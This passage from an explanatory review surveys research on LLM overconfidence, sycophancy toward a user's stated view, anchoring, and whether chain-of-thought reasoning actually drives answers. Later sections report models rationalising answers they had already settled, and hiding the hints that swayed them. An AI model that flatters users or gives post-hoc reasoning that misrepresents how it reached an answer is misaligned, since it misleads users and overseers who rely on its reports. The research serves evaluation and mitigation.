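Ordinary reasoning is the most informative comparison, because it also gives the model extra text but no opposing case. Arguing for each answer did better than ordinary reasoning on all six datasets, by 2 to 16 points. A plausible reason is that several chains of thought tend to defend the same answer, which makes the model more confident in it whether or not it is right. Having to argue for a rival answer shows the model how much can be said for it.

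The order of the explanations mattered almost as much as having them. Without shuffling, AUROC fell on every dataset, and on the two sets of reviews it fell below the score for guesses alone. Some of the benefit of shuffling may come from averaging, which smooths out random variation between replies. Averaging was a strong method by itself, since averaged guesses under varied prompts beat arguing every side on HANS and PIQA. Combining the two gave the best scores on those datasets (0.745 and 0.903) but lowered the scores on SNLI and Flipkart. On CommonsenseQA, sampling several chains of thought and counting how many agreed with the answer scored 0.818, close to the 0.835 for arguing every side.

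AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence figures. A model that said 99% after every right answer and 98% after every wrong one would score a perfect 1, even though its confidence in the wrong answers was far too high. Li and colleagues describe their results as better calibration, but the AUROC figures show better discrimination.

It is also unclear how well the result carries over to stronger models. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GLM-4 only on Flipkart. The method raised GLM-4's AUROC from 0.811 to 0.833 but GPT-4's only from 0.808 to 0.810. Argument Generation also produced smaller gains in larger models.

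### Several guesses and a search for flaws

The first column of the table above comes from a much cheaper prompt, which asks for alternatives without arguing for them:

> Give your three best answers and the probability that each one is correct.

Asking a model for a second and third answer might make it less overconfident. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a prompt that asked for five guesses. They used four reasoning models from around the start of 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. They compared the prompt with three others: one that asked only for an answer and a confidence level, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one that asked for a confidence level at each step. Averaged across the models, accuracy and calibration differed little between prompts. On the harder benchmarks, the models'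 stated confidence was typically above 85%, often for wrong answers.

Letting the models reason for longer did not fix their overconfidence. When it raised accuracy, calibration improved too, as it would for any overconfident model whose answers got better. But on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, accuracy rose only slightly and calibration error rose much more. Mei and colleagues also found that, on questions a model got wrong at every reasoning level, calibration error was higher with the most reasoning than with the least, by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. Accuracy on such questions is zero, so calibration error equals the average stated confidence, and the increase means the models became more confident in wrong answers.

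In the part of their study closest to an opposing case, a model answered a question, then a fresh copy read its reasoning in a second session and gave a new confidence in the same answer. One prompt asked the copy only to reason about how uncertain the answer was. A second told it to find flaws in the reasoning, and a third did the same but hid the first session's confidence. The copy wasn't asked for a new answer, so only changes in confidence could affect calibration.

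The neutral version sometimes made the models more overconfident. Looking for flaws improved calibration in o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, most clearly on SimpleQA, but worsened it in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude was the best calibrated of the models at the start, but after introspection the share of its confidence estimates between 90% and 95% nearly doubled. Asking a model to look for flaws therefore doesn't guarantee even that its stated confidence will fall.

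It is unclear whether o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 found real flaws or just lowered their stated confidence. Mei and colleagues measured calibration error, which falls in both cases if a model starts out overconfident. They describe cases where the model found a real flaw, but comparing the AUROC of its stated confidence before and after would have answered the question more directly.

Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) show in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* that a lower calibration error can mean little. They tested eight models that read both images and text, with 2 to 38 billion parameters, on about 2,000 questions about medical scans. All eight were overconfident, and the larger ones were not reliably better calibrated. Among prompts that asked a model to state its confidence, only a request for three guesses with probabilities consistently helped. Asking for step-by-step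 reasoning, asking for the confidence in a separate turn, and warning that confident errors would be penalised did not consistently help.

Even the three guesses helped only modestly. Byun and colleagues used a version of calibration error that puts equal numbers of answers in each group, because most of the stated figures sat close to 100%. For open-ended questions, the average error of the mid-sized models was 0.418 with the plain prompt and 0.358 with three guesses. A simple formula applied to the plain figures cut it to 0.100. The formula, called Platt scaling, replaces a stated confidence *c* with

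$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(Ac+B)}}$$

where the tester chooses *A* and *B* to fit a set of questions with known answers. If the answers stated at 95% are right about half the time, for instance, the formula learns to turn 95% into something near 50%.

The formula does not use the question, the scan or the answer. When *A* is positive, it also keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so the AUROC cannot change. Qwen3-VL-8B's AUROC on open-ended questions was 0.710 both before and after scaling. A scaffold that reduces calibration error without changing AUROC achieves no more than this formula, while generating much more text.

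Byun and colleagues had to add information to improve the ranking. They compared a model's answers to the original scan with its answers to a slightly altered copy, and used the comparison to score how likely the model was to be making things up. Combining that score with the stated confidence raised AUROC on open-ended questions from 0.710 to 0.771 for Qwen3-VL-8B, from 0.614 to 0.742 for InternVL3-8B and from 0.603 to 0.703 for LLaVA-NeXT-7B. On yes-or-no questions, it helped little or not at all. Similarly, an opposing case can improve discrimination only if it contains something the model's initial confidence didn't already reflect and the model takes that into account.

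### Confidence during a debate

In the debates that Prasad and Nguyen ran, models became more confident. Self-debate might be expected to make a model less confident, since every round brings another argument from the other side.

After each of its three speeches, a model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning. It made the first bet before seeing any of the opponent's case and the last after reading the opponent's opening and rebuttal. Different models debated each other in the first condition in the table, and a model debated a copy of itself in the others. Each row gives the average bet, in percent, from about 120 debaters in 60 debates.

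| Condition | After opening | After rebuttal | After final speech | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 | 10.3 |
| Copies, told the opponent was equally capable | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 11.1 |
| Same, with both bets public | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 | 10.7 |
| Copies, told the chance of winning was exactly 50% | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 | 7.1 |
| Copies, told the opponent was highly skilled | 63.9 | 67.5 | 70.6 | 6.7 |
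| Copies, told to consider losing | 67.0 | 68.2 | 70.1 | 3.1 |
| Copies, told to consider losing, third-person version | 71.0 | 74.4 | 76.7 | 5.7 |

The two debaters' chances of winning must add up to 100%, so if one has good reason to become more confident, the other should become less so. The average of their stated chances should therefore be 50%, however well they argue. By the end of the debates between different models, the average was 33 percentage points too high. In 61.7% of those debates, both sides put their chances above 75%.

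Under the instruction to consider losing, the model had to think about why it would win and also "explicitly consider why your opponent could win". This cut the rise in confidence from 11.1 points to about 3. However, these debaters also began about 3 points higher, so their final confidence was only about 5 points lower than in the ordinary self-debates and still 20 points too high. The effect varied between models. Gemini 2.0 Flash ended 6.6 points less confident than it began, and o3-mini ended 7.9 points more confident.

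Telling the models that they had exactly a 50% chance improved their average bet much more. But o3-mini then bet 50 after every opening and final speech, so its bets had a perfect average and contained no information about which side had argued better. The second row of the invented example shows the same general hedging.

All of these figures are about winning a debate on a policy motion, not whether a claim is true. A debater could think its position false and still expect to win, and a bet of money is only a rough stand-in for a probability. Prasad and Nguyen also couldn't check the bets against results. Their AI judges disagreed with one another and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate, and the side opposing the motion won about 70% of the time. Without reliable winners, nobody can calculate an AUROC, so the experiment can't show whether considering defeat made the bets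 more informative.

A session that has argued for an answer may be the wrong one to ask how likely that answer is to be right. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found a related problem without any debate. They showed six models a multiple-choice question with a proposed answer and asked how confident each model was in it. The same answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply in one version and in the user's message in the other.

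The models were more confident when the answer seemed to be their own. On average, the difference was 18 percentage points when they stated a percentage and 27 when they chose a phrase from "very low" to "very high". It was 16 points on a third measure, the probability a model gives to the word "true" when asked whether the answer is correct. For stated percentages, the difference was 35 points for Qwen3-30B but only 1.5 for Llama-3.1-70B. This fits Nikeghbal and colleagues' finding about arguments labelled as a model's own.

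Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting an answer as the user's when asking the model how confident it is in that answer. This lowered calibration error for stated percentages by 18 points on average, but that figure overstates the benefit. They asked about all four options for every question, so three quarters of the proposed answers were wrong, and a model that became less confident in everything would have scored much better. Even so, the result is another reason to give the two cases to a fresh session without saying which answer came first.

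### Forecasts

Forecasting suits a two-sided prompt because the user wants a probability, which can later be checked against events. Halawi and colleagues used such a prompt in the forecasting system they describe in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (February 2024). The model lists reasons why the answer might be no, then reasons why it might be yes, and only then gives a probability. But the candidate prompts they compared scored similarly, so the system's performance is little evidence of whether listing reasons on both sides helped.

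Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested such prompts and registered their analysis plan in advance. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, forecast 100 yes-or-no events in December 2024, after their training data ended. One question was whether Ukraine would regain control of Crimea by the end of the year. The researchers compared 37 prompts with a control prompt that asked only for a percentage. For some of the 37, the table shows the average distance of the forecasts from 50% and the change in Brier score, where a negative number is an improvement.

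| Prompt | Change in Brier score | Distance from 50% (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | – | 13.4 |
| Start from how often similar events happen | −0.011 | 15.9 |
| Think step by step | −0.011 | 17.2 |
| Pros and cons | −0.009 | 15.2 |
| Self-critique | −0.004 | 16.5 |
| Simulated debate | −0.003 | 13.9 |
| Warning about overconfidence | 0.000 | 13.7 |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | 19.9 |
| Propose, evaluate, select | +0.033 | 17.5 |

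The four models' average Brier scores were between 0.208 and 0.227, so the pros-and-cons prompt improved the score by about 4%. That improvement was not statistically significant even before correction for the number of prompts (its test value was 1.62, below the usual threshold of 1.96), though a small benefit remains possible. The simulated debate improved the score even less, and step-by-step reasoning without an assigned opposing side improved it slightly more than either. Only the last two prompts in the table had a statistically significant effect after the correction, and both made the forecasts worse.

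The prompts also didn't make the models hedge. Listing pros and cons moved forecasts slightly further from 50%, and the warning about overconfidence hardly moved them at all. A bolder forecast improves the Brier score only if the model is on the right side often enough. If every forecast is a distance *d* from 0.5, and a share *q* of them are on the right side, the expected score is

$$0.25+d^2-d\,(2q-1)$$

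Raising *d* from 0.134, the control's average, to 0.199, the average with Bayesian reasoning, lowers this score only if *q* is above about 67%. Real forecasts vary in distance, but the calculation shows how a prompt can worsen the score by making a model more decisive without making it better informed.

These models received only the question, whereas Halawi's system also retrieved news articles. A model arguing about next month's events from old training data has little evidence for either side, so the experiment may underestimate how much a two-sided prompt could help with current evidence. In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues tested combinations of prompts and added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, but again no prompt reliably improved forecasts.

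### What to measure before trusting a lower figure

The simplest check is to compare the drop in confidence after right answers with the drop after wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, with an average confidence of 92% on the right answers and 88% on the wrong ones. With one scaffold, these figures fall to 80% and 76%. The overall average is then 79%, almost equal to the model's accuracy, but the gap between right and wrong answers is still 4 points. With another scaffold, the figures fall to 88% and 60%. The overall average is 82%, slightly further from the accuracy, but the gap grows to 28 points. The second scaffold is much more useful, but a tester who looked only at average confidence would choose the first.

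This comparison needs the same answers in both conditions. If the scaffold can also change answers, the right and wrong groups will contain different questions, which will cause some of the difference in confidence. The cleanest design, which follows Mei and colleagues, fixes the answer first and asks only for a new confidence level. The tester can then let the model revise its answers in a separate run and count how many change.

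AUROC shows whether the ranking improved. The comparison should include methods that use no opposing case. One is to ask the plain question in several wordings and average the stated confidence, which Li and colleagues' results suggest is a strong method. Another is to sample several answers and use the share that agree as the confidence. Both should get the same amount of text as the scaffold. The number of wrong answers limits the precision of the result. With 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, an AUROC of 0.70 is uncertain by more than ±0.1, so a gain of 0.02 or 0.03 on 100 questions is very weak evidence of improvement.

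To find out whether the scaffold beats simple hedging, the tester can apply Platt scaling to the plain prompt's confidence figures, fitting the formula on half the questions and comparing Brier scores on the other half. If the scaled figures do as well as the scaffold's, the user can get the same benefit from the formula. If the scaffold has the better ranking but the worse Brier score, scaling its figures too may improve the score while keeping the ranking.

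A user who plans to act on the stated confidence can test how well it picks out errors. In the example with 100 questions, someone with time to check 20 answers would check the 20 with the lowest confidence. They would find about 4 of the 20 errors if the confidence were uninformative, and all 20 if it perfectly separated wrong answers from right ones. Li and colleagues ran a version of this test by discarding up to half of the answers, starting with the least confident. Accuracy on the rest rose by roughly 10 to 30 points, depending on the dataset, and reached 100% on IMDB.

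The test questions should resemble the ones the user will ask. The models that Mei and colleagues studied looked well calibrated on MMLU, where most of their answers were right, but were badly overconfident on SimpleQA.

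## Countering a question that suggests its own answer

Most of the experiments so far asked neutrally worded questions, but people often reveal the answer they expect. Someone who writes "Remote work is bad for productivity, isn't it?" has told the model what they think without offering the kind of argument that swayed the models in Kaur's study. Sycophancy is a shift in the model's answer towards the user's view without new evidence. Even an irrelevant number in the prompt can shift an estimate in a similar way. These slants are easier to counter than a model's own because the prompt writer can see them and knows what the opposite would be. The opposing case can then be a single step in which the model considers what the answer would be if the user had said the reverse.

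### Measuring the pull of the user's view

In *SWAY* (2026), Bhalla and Gligorić built pairs of prompts that differed only in the user's stance. For example, both prompts might ask whether video games make kids smarter, with one adding "It is certainly the case" and the other "It is certainly not the case." Neither addition contains evidence, so a model that answers the two prompts differently is responding to the stance. The stances ranged in commitment from "might" (low) through "probably" (medium) to "certainly" (high). They were phrased as plain statements, statements ending in a tag such as "isn't it?", requests to consider the claim, or questions.

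For yes-or-no questions, the score is

$$S=\log_{10}\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{user suggests yes})+\tau}{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{user suggests no})+\tau}$$

where *τ* is one millionth and prevents division by zero. If a model says yes to 60% of the questions when the user suggests yes and to 30% when the user suggests no, *S* is log₁₀ 2, or 0.30. A score of 1 means that the model says yes ten times as often when the user suggests it. A negative score means that it tends to go against the user.

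The score can mislead because it is a ratio. A rise from 10% to 20% scores 0.30, the same as a rise from 30% to 60%, though it involves a third as many answers. Shifts in opposite directions also cancel out. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in both versions. It says yes both times on 40, follows the user both times on 30 and contradicts the user both times on 30. It then says yes 70 times in each version and scores 0, although the user's stance changed its answers to 60 questions.

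Bhalla and Gligorić tested six models on debate questions, moral judgements about personal conflicts, and choices between two responses to a question, with 500 items of each kind. Most scores were positive, but they varied a lot with the form of the sentence. On the debate questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.18 with "It is certainly the case" and its opposite, so it said yes about 15 times as often when the user asserted the claim as when the user denied it. It scored −0.53 when the sentence ended with "isn't it?" or "is it?"

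### A scaffold that reverses the user's assumption

The scaffold opens with an instruction: "Do not be sycophantic. Do not let the user's premise influence your final answer." Ten worked examples follow, which stay the same for every question. Each contains a debate question, a user's opinion and short answers to five steps:

1. Note what the user's statement suggests, and say what you think.
2. Say what you would answer if the user had suggested the opposite.
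3. Decide which side is more plausible from general knowledge alone.
4. Say what you would answer if you ignored the user's assumption.
5. Consider both possibilities and give a final answer.

The model then answers a new question in the same format. The table shows scores on the debate questions at high commitment. The scores without the scaffold are averages over the four sentence forms.

| Model | Without scaffold | With scaffold |
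|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46 | −0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.35 | −0.37 |

Bhalla and Gligorić report a much larger drop for Opus, from 1.40 to 0.02. But 1.40 is close to Opus's score for a single form, "Consider that it is certainly the case" (1.39), so the average improvement was probably smaller. They also report that Llama's score fell from 0.97 to 0.07 at medium commitment.

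The scaffold can overcorrect, as it did with Haiku. At medium commitment, Haiku's average score was almost exactly 0 without the scaffold and −0.24 with it, meaning that with the scaffold it said yes about 1.7 times as often when the user suggested no as when the user suggested yes. At high commitment, Haiku already tended to contradict the user, and the scaffold slightly strengthened that tendency.

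The opening instruction was unreliable by itself. It reduced sycophancy in some models but increased it in Llama, made Haiku disagree with the user more, and helped least at high commitment, where it was needed most.

It is unclear which part of the scaffold produced the effect. Besides reversing the assumption, it adds ten examples, several intermediate answers and two steps that ask for the model's independent view. Bhalla and Gligorić didn't test a version without step 2. In five of the examples in the paper's appendix, the user doubts the claim, but step 1 wrongly says that the user's statement suggests it might be true, so the "opposite" assumption in step 2 is the one the user actually made. If the models received the examples in this form, an accurate reversal may not have been essential.

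In all ten examples, the answer in step 1 contradicts the user's real opinion, although the final answer agrees with the user in five. This could encourage a model to start by disagreeing, and may partly explain Haiku's overcorrection.

The debate questions have no agreed answers, so a score near zero shows that a model's answers are stable, not that they are correct. A model that always said yes would also score zero, but Bhalla and Gligorić ruled that out. Claude Sonnet, for example, said yes to 58.5% of the questions at low commitment. The same ten examples also reduced sycophancy in most models on the moral judgements and the choices between responses. But on those choices, Haiku overcorrected again, and Gemma became more sycophantic at medium commitment.

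A scaffold would be harmful if it made models ignore evidence as well as opinions. To check for this, Bhalla and Gligorić gave Claude Sonnet 100 debate questions, with or without a paragraph of evidence, and always used the scaffold. When the user suggested yes, Sonnet answered yes 42–43% of the time with no evidence, 57–59% with supporting evidence and 28–32% with opposing evidence. The evidence had a similar effect when the user suggested no. Sonnet therefore still responded to evidence, but without a comparison run that left out the scaffold, we can't tell whether it responded less than usual. Sonnet also wrote the evidence itself, and the printed example about fracking contains many exact figures with no sources.

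### Imagining the reverse or actually asking

Step 2 relies on the model to predict what it would have said to a different user. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested a similar kind of prediction with two older models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B. They wrote 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between roommates about washing up, with a full account from each party. Every prompt included both accounts and asked which side was right. Only the order of the accounts and the labels "my side" and "their side" changed.

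Swapping the labels moved GPT-4.1's log-odds of siding with a given party by 9.34 on average, in favour of the user. A shift of that size could raise a probability from about 1% to 99%. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic reversed the bias, to −5.94. Asking it to ignore which party was the user, or to answer as if it didn't know, reduced the bias but left it significant. Qwen remained strongly biased towards the user under all three instructions.

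Asking a fresh copy of the model that didn't know which side was the user's worked better. The researchers replaced the labels with random letters, as in "Person D's side", and gave the copy's verdict to the original model. GPT-4.1 followed that verdict 79% of the time and Qwen 85%, and the bias became much smaller. Both models were less likely to accept a verdict that went against the user. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, which is hard to establish from their choices alone. A user can avoid the bias by taking the copy's verdict directly.

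Newer models may overcorrect without any instruction. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as whether to drink coffee or tea. Each model had to say yes or no to both options, which cancels out its own preference. When the user said "I've settled on coffee" before asking whether it was the better choice, agreement averaged 24 points higher than with a neutral question, and it rose in 105 models. But when the user wrote "Coffee is the better choice, right?", many newer models agreed less than with the neutral question. GPT-5.6 Luna's agreement rose by 48 points after the statement and fell by 28 after "right?".

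This resembles Claude Sonnet's reversal when a statement ended in "isn't it?". Parikh suggests that these models are reacting to the sentence's structure, since both wordings reveal the same preference. A forced "no" could also be a refusal to judge, so less agreement doesn't always mean disagreement. Still, a model that resists one kind of leading question can go along with another, and a general warning against sycophancy may push it further in the wrong direction.

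### Numbers that pull an estimate

An anchor is a number that draws later estimates towards it. Experiments on anchors are older, but they compare several remedies. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), Lou and Sun asked GPT models to predict values such as temperatures and share prices. Each prompt gave a fact, usually a relevant one such as last week's figure. On 12 of the questions, some prompts also included an "expert" prediction as the anchor.

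Chain of thought, reflection and an instruction to ignore the prediction each did little to reduce its influence across the 12 questions. On one of these questions, GPT-4 answered 68 when the prompt contained no prediction. With a chain of thought, it answered about 76 after a high prediction and 61 after a low one. The two predictions were 16 apart, and GPT-4o's answers still differed by 15.6 when the prompt told it to ignore them.

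Showing GPT-4 both predictions at once worked better. On 8 of the 12 questions, including the example above, where it answered 68.5, its answer came close to the one it gave with no prediction. On the other four, each prediction alone had raised the answer, and showing both gave an answer between the two raised values. So a second anchor helps only if it moves the answer in the opposite direction from the first, and a user who doesn't know the unanchored answer can't be sure that it will. The benchmark was also GPT-4's own unanchored answer rather than the true value. An expert's prediction can be evidence, so moving towards it may have made some answers more accurate.

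Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, used numbers that gave the models less reason to follow them. For 60 questions, they first asked whether the answer was higher or lower than some number, then asked for the answer itself. They measured the pull as

$$\left|\frac{\text{median answer after high anchor}-\text{median answer after low anchor}}{\text{high anchor}-\text{low anchor}}\right|$$

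One question was about the water used to grow the world's avocados, with anchors of 3.65 and 10.85 billion cubic metres. If a model's median answers were 5 and 8, the pull would be 3/7.2, or 0.42. The researchers counted a question as anchored if the pull was above 0.4 and the difference was statistically significant. For another 40 questions, they compared the answers with and without an irrelevant statement before the question, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114."

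Across both types, the 11 models showed anchoring on 22% to 61% of the questions. Two reasoning models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, had the lowest rates, at 22% and 25%. The irrelevant numbers generally had less effect.

Asking a model to "rethink" its answer made anchoring more common, from 34.7% to 38.4% of questions for Llama-3.1-8B and from 40.0% to 48.0% for Qwen2.5-7B. A more specific prompt told the model to set its own criteria before answering and included the question "How would I assess this if no reference value is provided?" This cut Llama's rate to 24.7% but left Qwen's at 40.8%. Qwen anchored less often on the higher-or-lower questions, but its rate after irrelevant numbers rose from 35% to 50%. Perhaps the mention of a "reference value" drew attention to a number the model would otherwise have ignored.

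### Asking the question in both slants

A user can avoid relying on the model's imagination by asking the question twice, in separate sessions:

> I'm fairly sure that remote work lowers productivity. Does remote work lower productivity? Answer yes or no, then give your main reason.

> I'm fairly sure that remote work does not lower productivity. Does remote work lower productivity? Answer yes or no, then give your main reason.

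The versions should differ only in stance. Each is worth running a few times, because some answers change by chance. The user should compare the answers, not just the reasoning, since the reasoning may not mention the user's opinion even when that opinion changed the result.

If the answer follows the stated opinion both times, the model has given no independent support for either side, and the user should look for a fact that would settle the question. If the answer contradicts the opinion both times, the model is overcorrecting, and the user should remove any instruction against sycophancy. An answer that stays the same passes the test but may still be wrong.

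Comparing a slanted question with a neutral one is less reliable because the apparent bias depends partly on how the neutral question is worded. *SyPS* (2026) scores several slanted wordings this way. In Parikh's results, "right?" lowered agreement by an average of 7.1 points compared with "Is coffee the better choice?", by 1.4 points when the prompts named both drinks, and by 17.0 points compared with "Should I go with coffee?" Models said yes to these neutral questions 48%, 31% and 71% of the time, respectively.

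The same check works for disputes if the user swaps "my side" and "their side" and leaves both accounts unchanged. For estimates, the user can suggest a low number in one session and a high one in another. When the opinion or number is easy to remove, it is simpler to delete it and ask again in a new session. Asking both ways is most useful when the slant is hard to remove, for instance because the user's view shapes a long description of the problem.

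## Finding out whether the opposing case affected the answer

An opposing case can fill half of a model's response without affecting the answer. This is the reverse of the problem with a user's opinion, which can change the answer without appearing in the reasoning. In the example of Mercury and Venus, a model that has settled on Venus before it starts writing may offer a weak case for Mercury, based only on distance from the Sun, and then dismiss it. No case for Mercury would have changed the answer, so the reasoning is a post-hoc rationalisation.

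A second model could write exactly the same response after an honest weighing. It considers the case for Mercury, finds it weaker and keeps its answer. Ending where it began is not a fault, because a right answer ought to survive an objection. The two models differ in what they would have done with a better opposing case. For a question *q*, a first answer *a* and an opposing case *c*, the relevant quantity is

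$$P(\text{final answer}=a \mid q, a, c)$$

In the first model, this probability is about the same whatever *c* contains, while in the second it falls as *c* gets stronger. A transcript contains only one *c*, so nobody can tell the two models apart by reading it. Researchers with access to a language model's internal activations can look for signs that it settled on its answer early. Anyone else can change *c* and see whether the answer changes.

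### Answers that exist before the reasoning

Before reasoning models existed, researchers were already studying whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) documented models that gave convincing but misleading explanations for biased answers. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) cut chains of thought short or added mistakes to them, and found that larger models' answers sometimes didn't depend on the reasoning.

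*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) examines the internal workings of five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a statement follows from clues about the order of some objects, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

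The researchers trained a probe to predict each answer from the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the reasoning began. They averaged these activations separately over the training questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and those it went on to answer "no", and took the difference:

$$\mathbf w=\boldsymbol\mu_{\text{yes}}-\boldsymbol\mu_{\text{no}}$$

The more closely the activations for a new question align with **w**, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes". Its AUROC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

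The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The last two columns come from a separate test on 50 correct answers per task, and give the percentage that changed when Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, or with an edited version that pointed to the wrong answer.

| Task | Accuracy without → with reasoning (%) | AUROC before reasoning | Changed by ellipsis | Changed by wrong reasoning |
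|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 75.2 → 87.0 | 1.000 | 6 | 78 |
| Order of objects | 78.4 → 88.6 | 0.778 | 10 | 36 |
| Social acceptability | 87.0 → 86.4 | 0.998 | 0 | 14 |
| Sport | 79.6 → 87.0 | 0.961 | 10 | 42 |

On anachronisms, the probe almost perfectly distinguished cases where the model would later answer "yes" from those where it would answer "no". Because 13% of those answers were wrong, the probe must have detected the model's own answer and not just the correct one. In all five models, it did worst on the ordering puzzles, where one would most expect a model to work out the answer as it writes.

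The last two columns show that testing a scaffold only by deletion can make its reasoning look irrelevant when it isn't. Removing the reasoning about anachronisms changed few answers, but replacing it with wrong reasoning changed most of them. A model can settle on an answer before the reasoning and still change it when the reasoning supports a different one.

Predicting an answer early doesn't prove that the model has settled it, because the activations might only show which way the reasoning is likely to go. Cox and colleagues therefore also tried steering, which means changing a model's activations while it writes. At every token after the prompt, they replaced the activations **x** with

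$$\tilde{\mathbf x}=\mathbf x+\alpha\,\mathbf w$$

where *α* sets the strength and direction of the push. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and pushed it towards the wrong answer. This often flipped the answer, and it did so more often than an equally strong push in a random direction at right angles to **w**.

Some steered models produced a false premise that supported the new answer, such as the claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others stated the facts correctly and then drew the opposite conclusion. One wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand and then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest. In a random sample of 200 flipped answers, GPT-5-mini, acting as the grader, found both faults in 108, only a false premise in 47, and only a conclusion that didn't follow in 40.

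Cox and colleagues acknowledge that some flips may have bypassed the reasoning, because the steering also affected the tokens of the final answer. The results were also much weaker in GPT-OSS-20B, the one reasoning model they tested. The probe did well only on anachronisms, and steering hardly changed the model's answers on any task.

### When the answer is already in the conversation

In most scaffolds, the model can see its first answer while it writes the opposing case. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) studied a similar situation in *Catching rationalization in the act*. They gave three models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at one of the options. In one version of the hint, an expert suggested the option. In another, a hidden-looking tag in the prompt marked it as correct. In a third, the option appeared as the model's own previous reply, and the user asked the model to explain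 its reasoning and give a final answer.

The study ran the model with and without a hint. It called the model's reasoning "motivated" if the model chose the hinted option only when the hint was present, and "aligned" if it chose that option without the hint too. The two kinds of reasoning can read the same, just as a rationalisation can read like an honest weighing of both sides. Hints presented as the model's own previous reply produced more motivated reasoning than any other kind, including an expert's suggestion.

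The researchers kept only responses that never mentioned the hint, then tried to tell motivated answers from aligned ones. A probe that read the activations before any reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano after reading the whole response. A probe at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, though only slightly for Llama-3.1-8B. When the early probe was used to pick out motivated answers from all the others, its AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.82, so it is far from reliable for a single response.

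At the end of the reasoning, another probe could often identify the hinted option even when the model had rejected it. In one set-up, the probe's accuracy was 99% at the start of Qwen3-8B's reasoning, fell almost to chance in the middle and rose to 95% near the end. So activations can contain an answer that the model doesn't choose, and finding an answer there is not enough to show that it determined the model's conclusion.

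A model can also favour an answer without any hint. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, estimated how strongly three small models leaned towards each option before reasoning. They measured the strength of the leaning by its normalised entropy:

$$H=-\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}P(A_i\mid Q)\,\log P(A_i\mid Q)$$

Here *P*(*A<sub>i</sub>* | *Q*) is the probability of option *i* when the model answers question *Q* directly, and *n* is the number of options. A low *H* means the model leans strongly toward one option. With two options, an even split gives an *H* of 1, and a split of 95% to 5% gives 0.29.

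The most detailed analysis covers Mistral-7B on questions of everyday knowledge. When the model leaned strongly towards an answer, it wrote shorter reasoning, with more in favour of that answer and fewer reasons against the alternatives. It also tended to keep its first choice, even when it was wrong. When the model was more confident in a wrong answer, more of its errors came from the reasons it wrote, while its ability to follow those reasons to an answer changed much less.

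These are correlations, and an easy question may need less discussion. But if the pattern carries over to scaffolds, the bias is most likely to appear in the opposing case. A model that leans heavily towards one answer would write a weak case against it and then correctly reject that case.

Reasoning may help more when the prompt supplies the relevant facts. Wan and colleagues tested models on questions that depend on unstated facts, with and without those facts in the prompt. Adding the facts raised the gain from reasoning from 3.5 to 7.4 points for Mistral-7B and from 2.6 to 5.7 for Llama3-8B, but lowered it from 3.5 to 2.6 for OLMo2-7B.

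### Reasoning that hides a slant

Reasoning can reduce sycophancy but make the sycophancy that remains harder to detect. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on about 3,000 questions with a right answer and about 3,000 without one. Some prompts included a suggested answer, attributed to either the user or "a Stanford professor", and the models answered with or without written reasoning. For questions with a right answer, the suggested answer was always wrong.

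The table covers questions that a model answered correctly when nobody suggested an answer. Each cell gives the percentage of these questions on which the model switched to the suggested answer, first without reasoning and then with it.

| Model | User's suggestion | Professor's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1 → 17.2 | 16.0 → 25.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9 → 14.5 | 50.4 → 23.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1 → 23.9 | 77.3 → 44.2 |
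| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5 → 25.1 | 50.7 → 18.4 |
| o3-mini | 5.5 → 1.3 | 21.8 → 11.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.3 → 8.2 | 83.9 → 20.7 |

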